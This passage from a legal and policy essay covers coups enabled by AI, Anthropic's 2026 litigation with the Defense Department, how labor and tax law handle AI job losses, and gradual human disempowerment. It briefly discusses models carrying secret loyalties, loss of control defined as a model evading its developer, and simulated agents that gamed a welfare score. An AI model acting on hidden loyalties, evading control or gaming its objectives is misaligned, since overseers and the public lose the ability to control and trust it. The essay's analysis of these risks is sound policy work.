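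The doctrine protects private freedom. If the First Amendment bound newspapers, an editor might need a constitutional justification for rejecting an article. The doctrine also does not stop Congress from regulating companies by statute. In 1964 Congress used its power over interstate commerce to ban racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants. It could similarly require AI companies to look for secret loyalties, although the Constitution itself does not impose that duty.

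Some other countries apply constitutional rights to private parties. South Africa's Bill of Rights binds companies and individuals where the right is suited to it. German courts must interpret private law in light of constitutional rights, which can limit what powerful companies may do. In May 2019, four days before the European elections, Germany's Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore a small far-right party's page until the vote was over. A court with similar powers could order an AI developer to stop excluding a political party from its services.

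These rights would do less against a coup. They protect people who can show that a company has wronged them, which is hard to do when the wrong is a loyalty hidden inside a model. Citizens also generally have no right to stop a company from becoming powerful.

### Why criminal law arrives late

Criminal law does bind private people. Treason, insurrection and seditious conspiracy are federal crimes, and an executive who used AI weapons to seize Congress would almost certainly commit at least one. But some of these crimes are defined as if a coup needs many people.

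The Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or helping its enemies. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1807 that planning such a war was not treason unless men assembled for that purpose. It is unclear how a court would apply this to one person with a thousand drones. Seditious conspiracy lets prosecutors act before an attack, but it requires an agreement between at least two people. A leader who plotted only with AI systems would have no legal co-conspirator, and no human accomplice who might warn the police. Prosecutors could use the law against insurrection, which applies to individuals, but they might not have a case until the insurrection had begun.

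Prosecuting a president is even harder. Justice Department policy bars prosecuting a sitting president, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity for their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who organized a military coup would be immune. The majority accused the dissenters of fearmongering. Presidents can also pardon their supporters. Stewart Rhodes, who led the Oath Keepers militia, was sentenced to 18 years in prison for seditious conspiracy over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, but President Trump commuted the sentence on his first day back in office.

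A South Korean court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection in February 2026, more than 14 months after he declared martial law. The court could do so only because his attempt had failed. A coup leader who succeeds usually controls the prosecutors, so the threat of punishment deters only people who think they might fail.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026, a dispute over military AI tested how the Constitution applies when a developer tries to limit a government's use of its AI. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of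 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing. It also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. State law did not impose a limit either, because California's SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity.

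On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes on March 3. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*,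 the government described one of the designations much more narrowly in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations on March 26, 27 days after the announcement. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute covers sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Anthropic cannot alter Claude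 or shut it down once it runs on the department's systems. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of the department's most senior officials had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Lin rejected the claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

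In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person", not only by an adversary. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from performing some tasks for government users. It also noted that a disagreement about an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as intended.

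The judges also disagreed with Lin about the motive. In Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh quotes their reasoning that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years without being punished, and that the department acted only when negotiations failed. Lin thought the timing suggested the opposite, because no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington because she concluded that the statute did not authorize the designation, so she did not consider free speech.

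On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

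Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons, because both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier. The Constitution may protect a company from punishment for criticizing the government without protecting citizens from the uses the company criticized. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

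If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, it could also weaken Forethought's proposals for developers. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The majority treated restrictions inside Claude as evidence of a security risk, so a department might treat a model's training to refuse illegal orders the same way.

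### Whether older checks can adapt

Some people expect constitutional checks to survive AI as they survived earlier technologies. Lincoln used the telegraph to direct his generals and Franklin Roosevelt used radio to speak directly to voters, but neither became a dictator. In 1937, a few months after Roosevelt won 46 of 48 states, Congress refused to let him add justices to the Supreme Court. After investigating abuses by the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, Congress required them to get warrants from a special court for much of their domestic surveillance.

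Federalism helps too. The states run elections, so a president cannot cancel one with a single order. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that the federal government cannot make local police carry out a federal program. Federal agencies often need local help, so a state that refuses to assist with deportations, for example, can slow them considerably.

This history is a good reason to doubt that AI will make constitutions useless, but a weaker reason to think they will adapt in time. The Supreme Court allowed the police to tap telephones without a warrant in 1928 and did not reverse itself until 1967. During those 39 years, agents had to listen to the calls, which limited how many people they could monitor. A government with AI would not have that limit, and it would have less need for local police. Elections remain a strong check on unpopular presidents, but only if officials count the votes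 honestly and a president who loses leaves office.

The other common reply is that unelected companies should not police governments. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Hegseth similarly accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but maintained that Anthropic could decline to supply its technology for two uses.

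Such a refusal gives a company more power when it has no rivals. If the government can switch to another developer within hours, as it did in February, the refusal does little to stop the government or protect the public. If only one company can supply the AI that an army needs, its refusal could prevent a coup, but its executives would also have a dangerous amount of control over the army. Forethought also objects that companies often cannot see how a government uses their models, because the contracts forbid them to keep the data.

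Forethought wants legislatures to set the rules. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, the ban would apply whichever company supplied the model, and company executives would not have to decide which wars or investigations deserved support. But a president who wanted those powers could veto the bill, and Congress could override the veto only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

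## Job losses from AI and the laws that deal with them

Job losses from AI do not clearly belong to antitrust, constitutional or treaty law. Antitrust law can stop employers from conspiring to hold down wages, but an insurer that replaces its claims handlers with software does not harm competition. The US Constitution gives nobody a right to keep a job at a private company. The International Labour Organization sets standards on dismissals, but they bind mainly the governments that ratify them. Countries usually deal with lost jobs through labor, tax and social insurance law. How well those laws work depends heavily on whether AI is causing mass layoffs, gradual job cuts or a fall in hiring.

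### The evidence in late 2026

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected it to gain about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because people left the labor force, and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

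The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November, or 28 percent, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The total for the year of cuts linked to AI was 142,393, less than one in a thousand American jobs. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate named AI as a factor in its own. But employers in all industries announced 41 percent fewer cuts through November than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

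These figures record what employers say, and some announced cuts never happen. Companies may blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales because they want to look modern, or hide AI's role to avoid a public argument. The figures also leave out jobs that employers decided not to fill and jobs that AI creates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs compared 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers, though few laid-off graphic designers are likely to get those construction jobs.

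Payroll records can show a fall in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records from a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

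Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent. The gap for young workers came mainly from less hiring rather than more departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it appeared before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology companies or account for remote work and rising interest rates.

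In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no measurable change in earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations, even though most employers in them had adopted chatbots. Their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 workers to monthly government records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a paper on the same project, ruled out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, even in early-career jobs. But the records end in December 2024, when AI agents were far less capable.

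Other studies are just as divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites evidence from Sweden that resembles the American pattern, and a study of online job advertisements in 110 economies that does not. In that study, advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

If AI has already left many people without work, most of them were probably never hired in the first place, rather than laid off. Large layoffs could still come later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs.

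### Laws that respond to a dismissal

Five kinds of law deal directly with lost jobs. Unlike antitrust law, they all recognize losing a job as a harm, but none binds an AI developer except toward its own employees.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What workers get | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notice (US WARN Act) | Employers with at least 100 workers, not counting most part-timers | Within 30 days at one site: a closure that costs 50 jobs, a layoff of 500, or a layoff of 50 to 499 that affects a third of the staff | 60 days' notice | Workers, unions and local governments, who can sue |
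| Unemployment insurance (US) | States, which tax employers to pay for it | Someone with enough recent earnings loses a job without being at fault | Part of the old wage, for up to 26 weeks in most states | State agencies under federal supervision |
| Retraining (US) | States and local boards, within their budgets | A worker qualifies and a place is free | Courses and job counseling, usually after the loss | The Labor Department, though workers have no general right to a place |
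| Collective bargaining (US) | Employers whose workers have a union | The union demands talks on a subject the law covers | Whatever the contract provides | The National Labor Relations Board and arbitrators |
| Consultation on layoffs (EU) | Employers with more than 20 workers at a site | For example, 30 planned layoffs within 30 days at a site with 300 workers | Talks on avoiding the cuts, and normally 30 days between official notice and dismissal | National authorities and courts |

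The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act works best when a factory closes suddenly, because two months' notice lets people look for work while they are still being paid. But it doesn't save jobs, and an employer that ignores it usually owes at most 60 days of back pay and benefits, about what obeying the law would have cost.

Slow job cuts can avoid the WARN Act entirely. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and gave AI as one of its reasons. Suppose a plant with 1,200 workers lays off 300 of them over four years, or about 19 every three months. The WARN Act can add up separate layoffs within 90 days, but 19 is well below its threshold of 50. It is also just below the alternative European threshold of 20 layoffs in 90 days. If the plant instead doesn't replace people who retire, there are no layoffs to count. That is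 kinder to the current staff, and may be the best way to automate a plant, but it leaves 300 fewer openings for people who would have applied.

*Unemployment insurance* has no minimum number of layoffs, so it covers a worker who is the only one laid off. It is less useful when a whole occupation shrinks, because benefits may end long before a worker has learned another trade. It usually pays nothing to new graduates, who have no recent earnings, or to freelancers. American employers pay higher unemployment taxes after they lay people off but not after they stop hiring. The increase is usually small, but it gives companies one more reason to shrink by leaving jobs unfilled.

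Retraining could in principle help everyone, including people who have never had a job, but it is hard to know what to teach. If AI became able to do the new work during a two-year course, the student would have to start again. Programs that train people for particular local employers have raised earnings in several randomized trials, while general access to training has had weaker results. A US program once gave training and longer benefits to workers displaced by foreign trade, but Congress let it lapse in 2022. It had never covered workers displaced by software alone.

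A union can negotiate before any jobs are lost. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won limits on how film and television studios use AI, along with minimum numbers of writers for many series. Staffing minimums are among the few rules that protect jobs no one holds yet. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. The Supreme Court also held in 1981 that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, only over the effects on workers. Enforcement can also be interrupted. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, lacked the quorum to decide cases for most of 2025 after President Trump fired one of its members that January.

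European workers have a stronger position. Besides the rules on mass layoffs, a 2002 EU directive requires many employers with at least 50 workers to inform and consult staff about how employment is likely to develop, so it can apply even when jobs disappear slowly. In Germany, elected works councils can hire an expert on AI at the employer's expense and often negotiate compensation for major changes. But consultation rarely gives workers a veto, and it doesn't include job applicants. European governments have instead promised young people an offer of work, education or training within four months, though the EU recommendation behind this promise is not binding.

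If Briggs is right and companies save their layoffs for the next recession, these laws will be more useful than they are now. Mass layoffs would trigger notice and consultation requirements, and most of the people dismissed would qualify for benefits. The laws are weakest when a company stops hiring junior staff but dismisses nobody, which is the pattern the American payroll data suggest.

### Whether redistribution belongs in the tax system

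A government could try to close this gap by making companies keep or create jobs. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the standard economic argument against such rules in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). Redistributing income from rich to poor discourages work, whether through income taxes or legal rules, because people keep less of any extra income they earn. But a legal rule chosen for its effect on incomes also distorts the activity it regulates.

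In a simplified version of their proof, a person who earns *y* pays tax *t(y)*, and a rule costs that person a further *r(y)*, which is negative for people who gain. The rule also wastes some resources. If the legislature replaces it with an efficient rule and sets the tax at *t(y) + r(y)*, everyone keeps as much as before at each level of income, so nobody has a new reason to work less. The government can then share out the resources that the old rule wasted.

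For example, an insurer pays a claims handler $60,000 a year, and AI could do the same work for $10,000. Replacing the handler would save the insurer $50,000. If the handler then finds a job that pays $25,000, the handler loses $35,000. The government could tax the insurer's owners $35,000 and give it to the handler, who would be no worse off, and the owners would still gain $15,000. A ban on the replacement would prevent that gain.

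The argument depends on the saving being larger than the worker's loss. If the handler in the example found no other work, the loss would be $60,000 and the saving still only $50,000, so no transfer could fully compensate the handler without leaving the other side worse off. Kaplow and Shavell also mostly assume that people differ only in income. An income tax treats a clerk who has always earned $25,000 the same as a claims handler whose income has just fallen to $25,000, though only the handler has lost a career. Cash compensation also does not replace whatever else people valued in their work, or spare them from depending on the state.

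The strongest objection is that Congress may never enact the transfers. Kaplow and Shavell compare a rule with a tax change that could replace it, but that tax change helps workers only if Congress passes it. American experience with Chinese imports supports the objection. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that in the areas most exposed to those imports, government benefits rose by only about a tenth as much as earnings fell.

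Defenders of the argument can reply that a legislature unwilling to pay displaced workers is unlikely to pass strict laws to protect their jobs either. That is often true, but unions, courts and agencies can sometimes act when legislators don't. The argument is a good reason not to make AI developers hold back useful models to preserve jobs, provided someone actually compensates the workers who lose theirs.

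### Whether AI safety should include jobs

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that the field of AI safety should take responsibility for jobs as well. They argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the disruption of people's agency and economic dignity at work, and they worry that automation is moving faster than society can adapt. Standard economic models assume that people save during steady careers and spend the savings in retirement. If AI makes careers unpredictable, people can't plan this way, and those with little savings suffer most.

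One study found 21 percent fewer advertisements for online writing and coding jobs after ChatGPT appeared. This is stronger evidence about freelancers than about most employees, but unemployment insurance and laws requiring notice of layoffs usually don't cover freelancers.

Hazra and colleagues recommend support for displaced workers, more attention to workers' interests, open training data with royalties for creative workers, better detection of AI-generated content, and a broader range of people involved in making policy. Most of this would not require developers to prove anything about employment, and governments would have to do much of it. A defender of narrow safety duties could accept nearly the whole list and still object to calling it AI safety.

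In *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), the independent researcher Kandasamy reviewed 32 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none sets a measurable, enforceable limit on the displacement of workers across an economy. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats software that helps choose job applicants as high-risk, but a company can make that software perfectly fair and still use other AI systems to eliminate thousands of jobs.

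The review covers rules about AI, so it does not show that labor and tax laws leave the harm from job losses uncovered. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays individuals after they lose their jobs. But like the AI rules, labor and tax laws set no level of job loss that automatically obliges a government to slow automation or spend more on retraining.

Kandasamy proposes a single score that multiplies measures of people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so a country could not make up for a collapse in one by doing well on the others. Governments would use the score to set limits on automation and minimum levels of redistribution and employment. But in simulations, AI agents trained to maximize their rewards satisfied the score with high automation and little redistribution. Kandasamy concludes that a minimum level of redistribution needs to be enforced separately. A government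 that used the score would also have to rely on estimates of how automation affects wellbeing, which are much less certain than an unemployment rate.

Kandasamy calls displacement "emergent" because it comes from many uses of AI, each of which may comply with the rules. This is why safety rules for individual models miss it. It also supports the main reply to Hazra and colleagues, that a developer cannot demonstrate effects that depend on whom its customers hire. Economists with years of payroll records still can't say how much of the 19 percent gap AI caused, and no developer could predict such a gap well enough for a regulator to approve or reject a model on that basis.

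But developers do have useful evidence. Anthropic sorts users' requests to Claude by task and publishes the results in the Anthropic Economic Index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on this index to distinguish occupations where AI was used to replace work from those where it was used to assist people. Anthropic publishes the index voluntarily and could stop. A law could require every large developer to publish similar data.

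### Reporting AI layoffs

Governments have mostly tried to get this information from employers instead. Since March 2025, New York's form for layoff notices has asked companies whether automation contributed to the cuts. By early 2026, reportedly none of about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box. The state did not define how much automation had to contribute, and a company gained nothing by saying yes, though it is also possible that AI played no part in the cuts.

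In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they laid off, hired and retrained because of AI. They would also report vacancies they decided not to fill because of AI, which layoff notices do not cover. The Senate referred the bill to its labor committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

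A reporting law would make the data more complete, but employers would still have to judge what AI had caused. If a bank's 40 programmers become twice as productive and the bank also loses customers, its managers may not know which change led them to stop recruiting. Facts that need no such judgment, such as the number of junior staff hired each quarter and the amount spent on AI, would be more reliable, and economists could use them to compare companies.

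### Taxing automation

A tax on automation could slow the replacement of workers and pay for helping them. American tax law currently tends to favor automation instead. An employer that pays someone $60,000 owes $4,590 in federal payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare, but owes no similar tax on an AI subscription. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. In 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately.

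Few governments have gone far in using taxes to discourage automation. The European Parliament rejected a proposed robot tax in 2017. South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation the same year, which some people called the first robot tax, though it imposed no new tax. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines, but Congress has not adopted it.

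Economists who favor such a tax usually want a small or temporary one. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, estimates that the best tax on industrial robots would be between 1 and 3.7 percent. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, argues that a government should tax robots only while workers who are too old to change occupation are still employed. Both studies mainly concern machines that replace routine work. If AI replaced new skills as quickly as people learned them, the case for a temporary tax would last much longer.

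The tax would be hard to design for AI. If companies paid for each worker they replaced, an old insurer that dismissed 500 people would owe a lot, while a new insurer that had used AI from the start would owe nothing and could take the old one's customers. A tax on AI developers' revenue, which Amodei suggested in 2025 at a rate of perhaps 3 percent, would avoid this problem. It would also be easier to collect, because a few large companies would pay most of it. But it would fall equally on a hospital that used AI to help its nurses and one that used AI to replace them, so it would be better for raising money for displaced workers than for preventing displacement.

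## Gradual disempowerment and the lack of a responsible party

A tax on AI developers could support displaced workers, but it would also leave the government less dependent on people's work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues build on worries like this to argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI systems never rebel and nobody stages a coup. The machine learning conference ICML accepted a version of the paper as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

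### How people could lose influence without a takeover

A summary by a careers nonprofit, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, divides the argument into six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human interests fairly well. They still produce wars and pollution, but most people have become richer and live longer than their ancestors did.
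2. Voting and consumer demand help to keep these systems in line, and so does their need for human work and thought.
3. As AI does more of the work, that need weakens, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. AI will often beat people in the competition for important roles, partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly.
5. Drift in one system spreads to others. For example, companies with no employees might lobby for laws that suit companies with no employees.
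6. People could end up with too little influence to reverse the process. In the extreme case, humanity could die out.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. History supports only a weaker version of this, in which being needed protects people mainly when they can refuse to work, pay or fight. Planters in the American South, for example, needed enslaved workers and treated them terribly.

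Institutions would adopt AI for ordinary reasons. A hospital might stop using human surgeons because machines kill fewer patients, and Duvenaud expects people to see a hospital that kept human surgeons as irresponsible. A company's directors might overrule their AI system once, watch the share price fall, and never do it again. A tax office might automate its audits to catch more fraud, and find ten years later that nobody on the staff understands the system well enough to change it.

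Culture would change in a similar way. People have always been both the makers and the audience of songs, jokes and political ideas, and groups whose customs harmed them too much tended to disappear. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. AI systems could produce and pass on ideas without depending on the survival of any human group.

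None of these decisions has to break a law, and each might be right for the organization that makes it. This directly challenges the case for narrow duties. Defenders say a developer should answer only for what it controls, but no developer, customer or official controls this outcome, so that principle would excuse everyone. They also want to leave broad social risks to legislatures, courts and voters, but people would be losing the influence they have through those institutions.

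### What happens when the state pays everyone

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another shifts the burden onto the second. If the economy stops providing for people, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and share out the money. People then depend on the state, and somebody has to hold the state accountable.

A hypothetical country has 10 million adults who each earn $50,000 a year. The state takes 30 percent of their wages, or $150 billion, and raises $50 billion from other taxes. AI then cuts average earnings to $5,000, so the tax on wages brings in only $15 billion. The state raises $500 billion elsewhere, mostly from AI companies, and pays every adult $31,500. Each adult still has $35,000 to spend after tax, and the state still has $200 billion for everything else.

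But 90 percent of people's spending money now comes from the state. Before the change, if everyone had stopped work for a month, the state would have lost $12.5 billion, about 6 percent of its annual revenue. Now it would lose $1.25 billion, about a quarter of 1 percent. The state could ruin almost anyone by stopping their payments.

Duvenaud also expects such payments to make politics less stable. If lobbying for a larger payment became the only way to get ahead, many citizens would become full-time activists, and governments would have a reason to reduce these activists' influence.

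None of this is a good reason to refuse redistribution. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that democracy needs less inequality to succeed, so redistribution is essential if AI is to strengthen democracy. People with neither wages nor payments would have even less power than people who live on payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution solves the loss of income but doesn't restore people's influence.

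The money might also not be available. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models European countries that tax labor more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises economic output by 12 percent but moves income toward capital, and further automation of the public sector worsens government finances in all but two EU member states. Foreign ownership makes this worse, because profits that go abroad can escape both consumption and capital taxes. The model leaves out job losses, which would probably increase the shortfall. A state like the one in the example would have to rewrite its tax system before it could stop relying on taxes on wages.

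### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' earnings. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares a state funded by AI to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It argues that oil revenue removes a government's incentive to look after its people, and that legislatures should tax AI before they lose that incentive too.

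The paper is wrong to say that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. These two countries better illustrate how people can be comfortable but have little say in how they are governed. During the Arab Spring in 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new benefits, and his government banned protests. The king evidently still feared unrest, but a ruler with automated police might not need to spend money to prevent it.

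Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Norway was a stable democracy when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it remained one. Its example suggests that countries with strong institutions could stay democratic after a change in who funds the state. But Norway still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials, and advanced AI might replace people in all of these roles.

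### Why no existing law applies

Existing law covers gradual disempowerment poorly, as measured by the six questions about coverage, mainly because there is no one to hold responsible. Suppose a country's companies, ministries and media hand most of their decisions to AI over 25 years. Thousands of organizations would have contributed, and a court could not determine which of them had wronged the public.

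Better tracking of AI systems would not solve this problem. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose that AI agents act through special corporations with human owners, so that the law can connect each harmful act to a person. This would help a victim of fraud, but in the 25-year example, investigators using a perfect record would find thousands of people who had obeyed the law.

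Gradual disempowerment also lacks an event that would start a case. Antitrust cases start when a company excludes its rivals, constitutional cases when an official exceeds a power or violates a right, and layoff cases when an employer dismisses workers. A ministry does none of these things when it follows its AI system's advice 60 percent of the time one year and 63 percent the next.

The table compares current law with an imaginary duty that would require developers to assess gradual disempowerment.

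| Question | Antitrust, constitutional and labor law | A developer duty that named this risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Companies, officials and employers, each for their own conduct | The developer of a frontier model |
| What triggers it? | A violation or a dismissal | The release of a new model |
| Does it recognize the harm? | Only parts of it, such as lost jobs or violated rights | Yes, but nobody agrees how to measure it |
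| What remedy follows? | Court orders, damages or benefits | The developer publishes its findings, changes the model or withholds it |
| Does the remedy come in time? | Usually after the harm | Before release, but perhaps decades before the effects are clear |
| Who enforces it? | Mostly the state, which may itself be drifting | Mostly the same state |

A developer duty would do better at identifying who is responsible and what triggers the duty. A legislature can name the developer and each new model, even though neither causes disempowerment alone. The duty would do little better on remedies, since ministries could replace a withheld model with a competitor's.

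Current developer duties already cover loss of control, but they do not help with gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that human disempowerment closely resembles loss of control, because in both cases people lose power over things they care about. California's law defines loss of control more narrowly, requiring that a model evade the control of its developer or user. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, society as a whole loses control even though the models obey.

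### Measuring human influence

Lost influence has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike pollution, which a law can limit in kilograms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and permanently losing any realistic means of getting it back. This sensibly separates disempowerment from ordinary delegation, since people who let an AI system manage the power grid can still replace it. But a regulator could hardly prove that the loss was permanent until it was too late. Someone would also have to decide which kinds of influence matter, and reasonable people would disagree.

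Researchers have made more progress with individuals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified notation, its index is

*D = V(alone) − E[V(advised)]*

*V(alone)* is what the person could have achieved without the adviser. *E[V(advised)]* is the expected value of how the person carries on after a period of taking advice, judged by the person's original goals. If a shop owner alone could have reached an outcome worth 70 points, but can expect only 55 after three years of following advice, the index is 15. The paper leaves for future work the case in which the advice changes the owner's goals.

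The main worry about cultural disempowerment is that AI could change people's goals. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. It argues that if AI gradually changes what people find beautiful or worth defending, they will not feel that they have lost anything, because they will want different things. But tastes have always changed, so an index would have to distinguish manipulation from an honest change of mind.

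The best data so far come from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzed about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users were coming to hold false beliefs, or to judge and act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users treated the AI as an authority, or seemed to copy its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Among conversations that users had rated, those with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, though the researchers do not know why.

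This study measures what happens to individuals, so it can't show whether voters are losing influence over their government. A country could score well on its measures while the country's ministries ran almost entirely on AI. The study does show that developers could investigate this risk and share data on it, though none could yet prove that a model will not contribute to it.

### Whether it is a separate risk

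Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment are really cases of either misalignment, the familiar problem of AI systems not faithfully serving people, or concentration of power, in which a small group ends up with the power that everyone else has lost.

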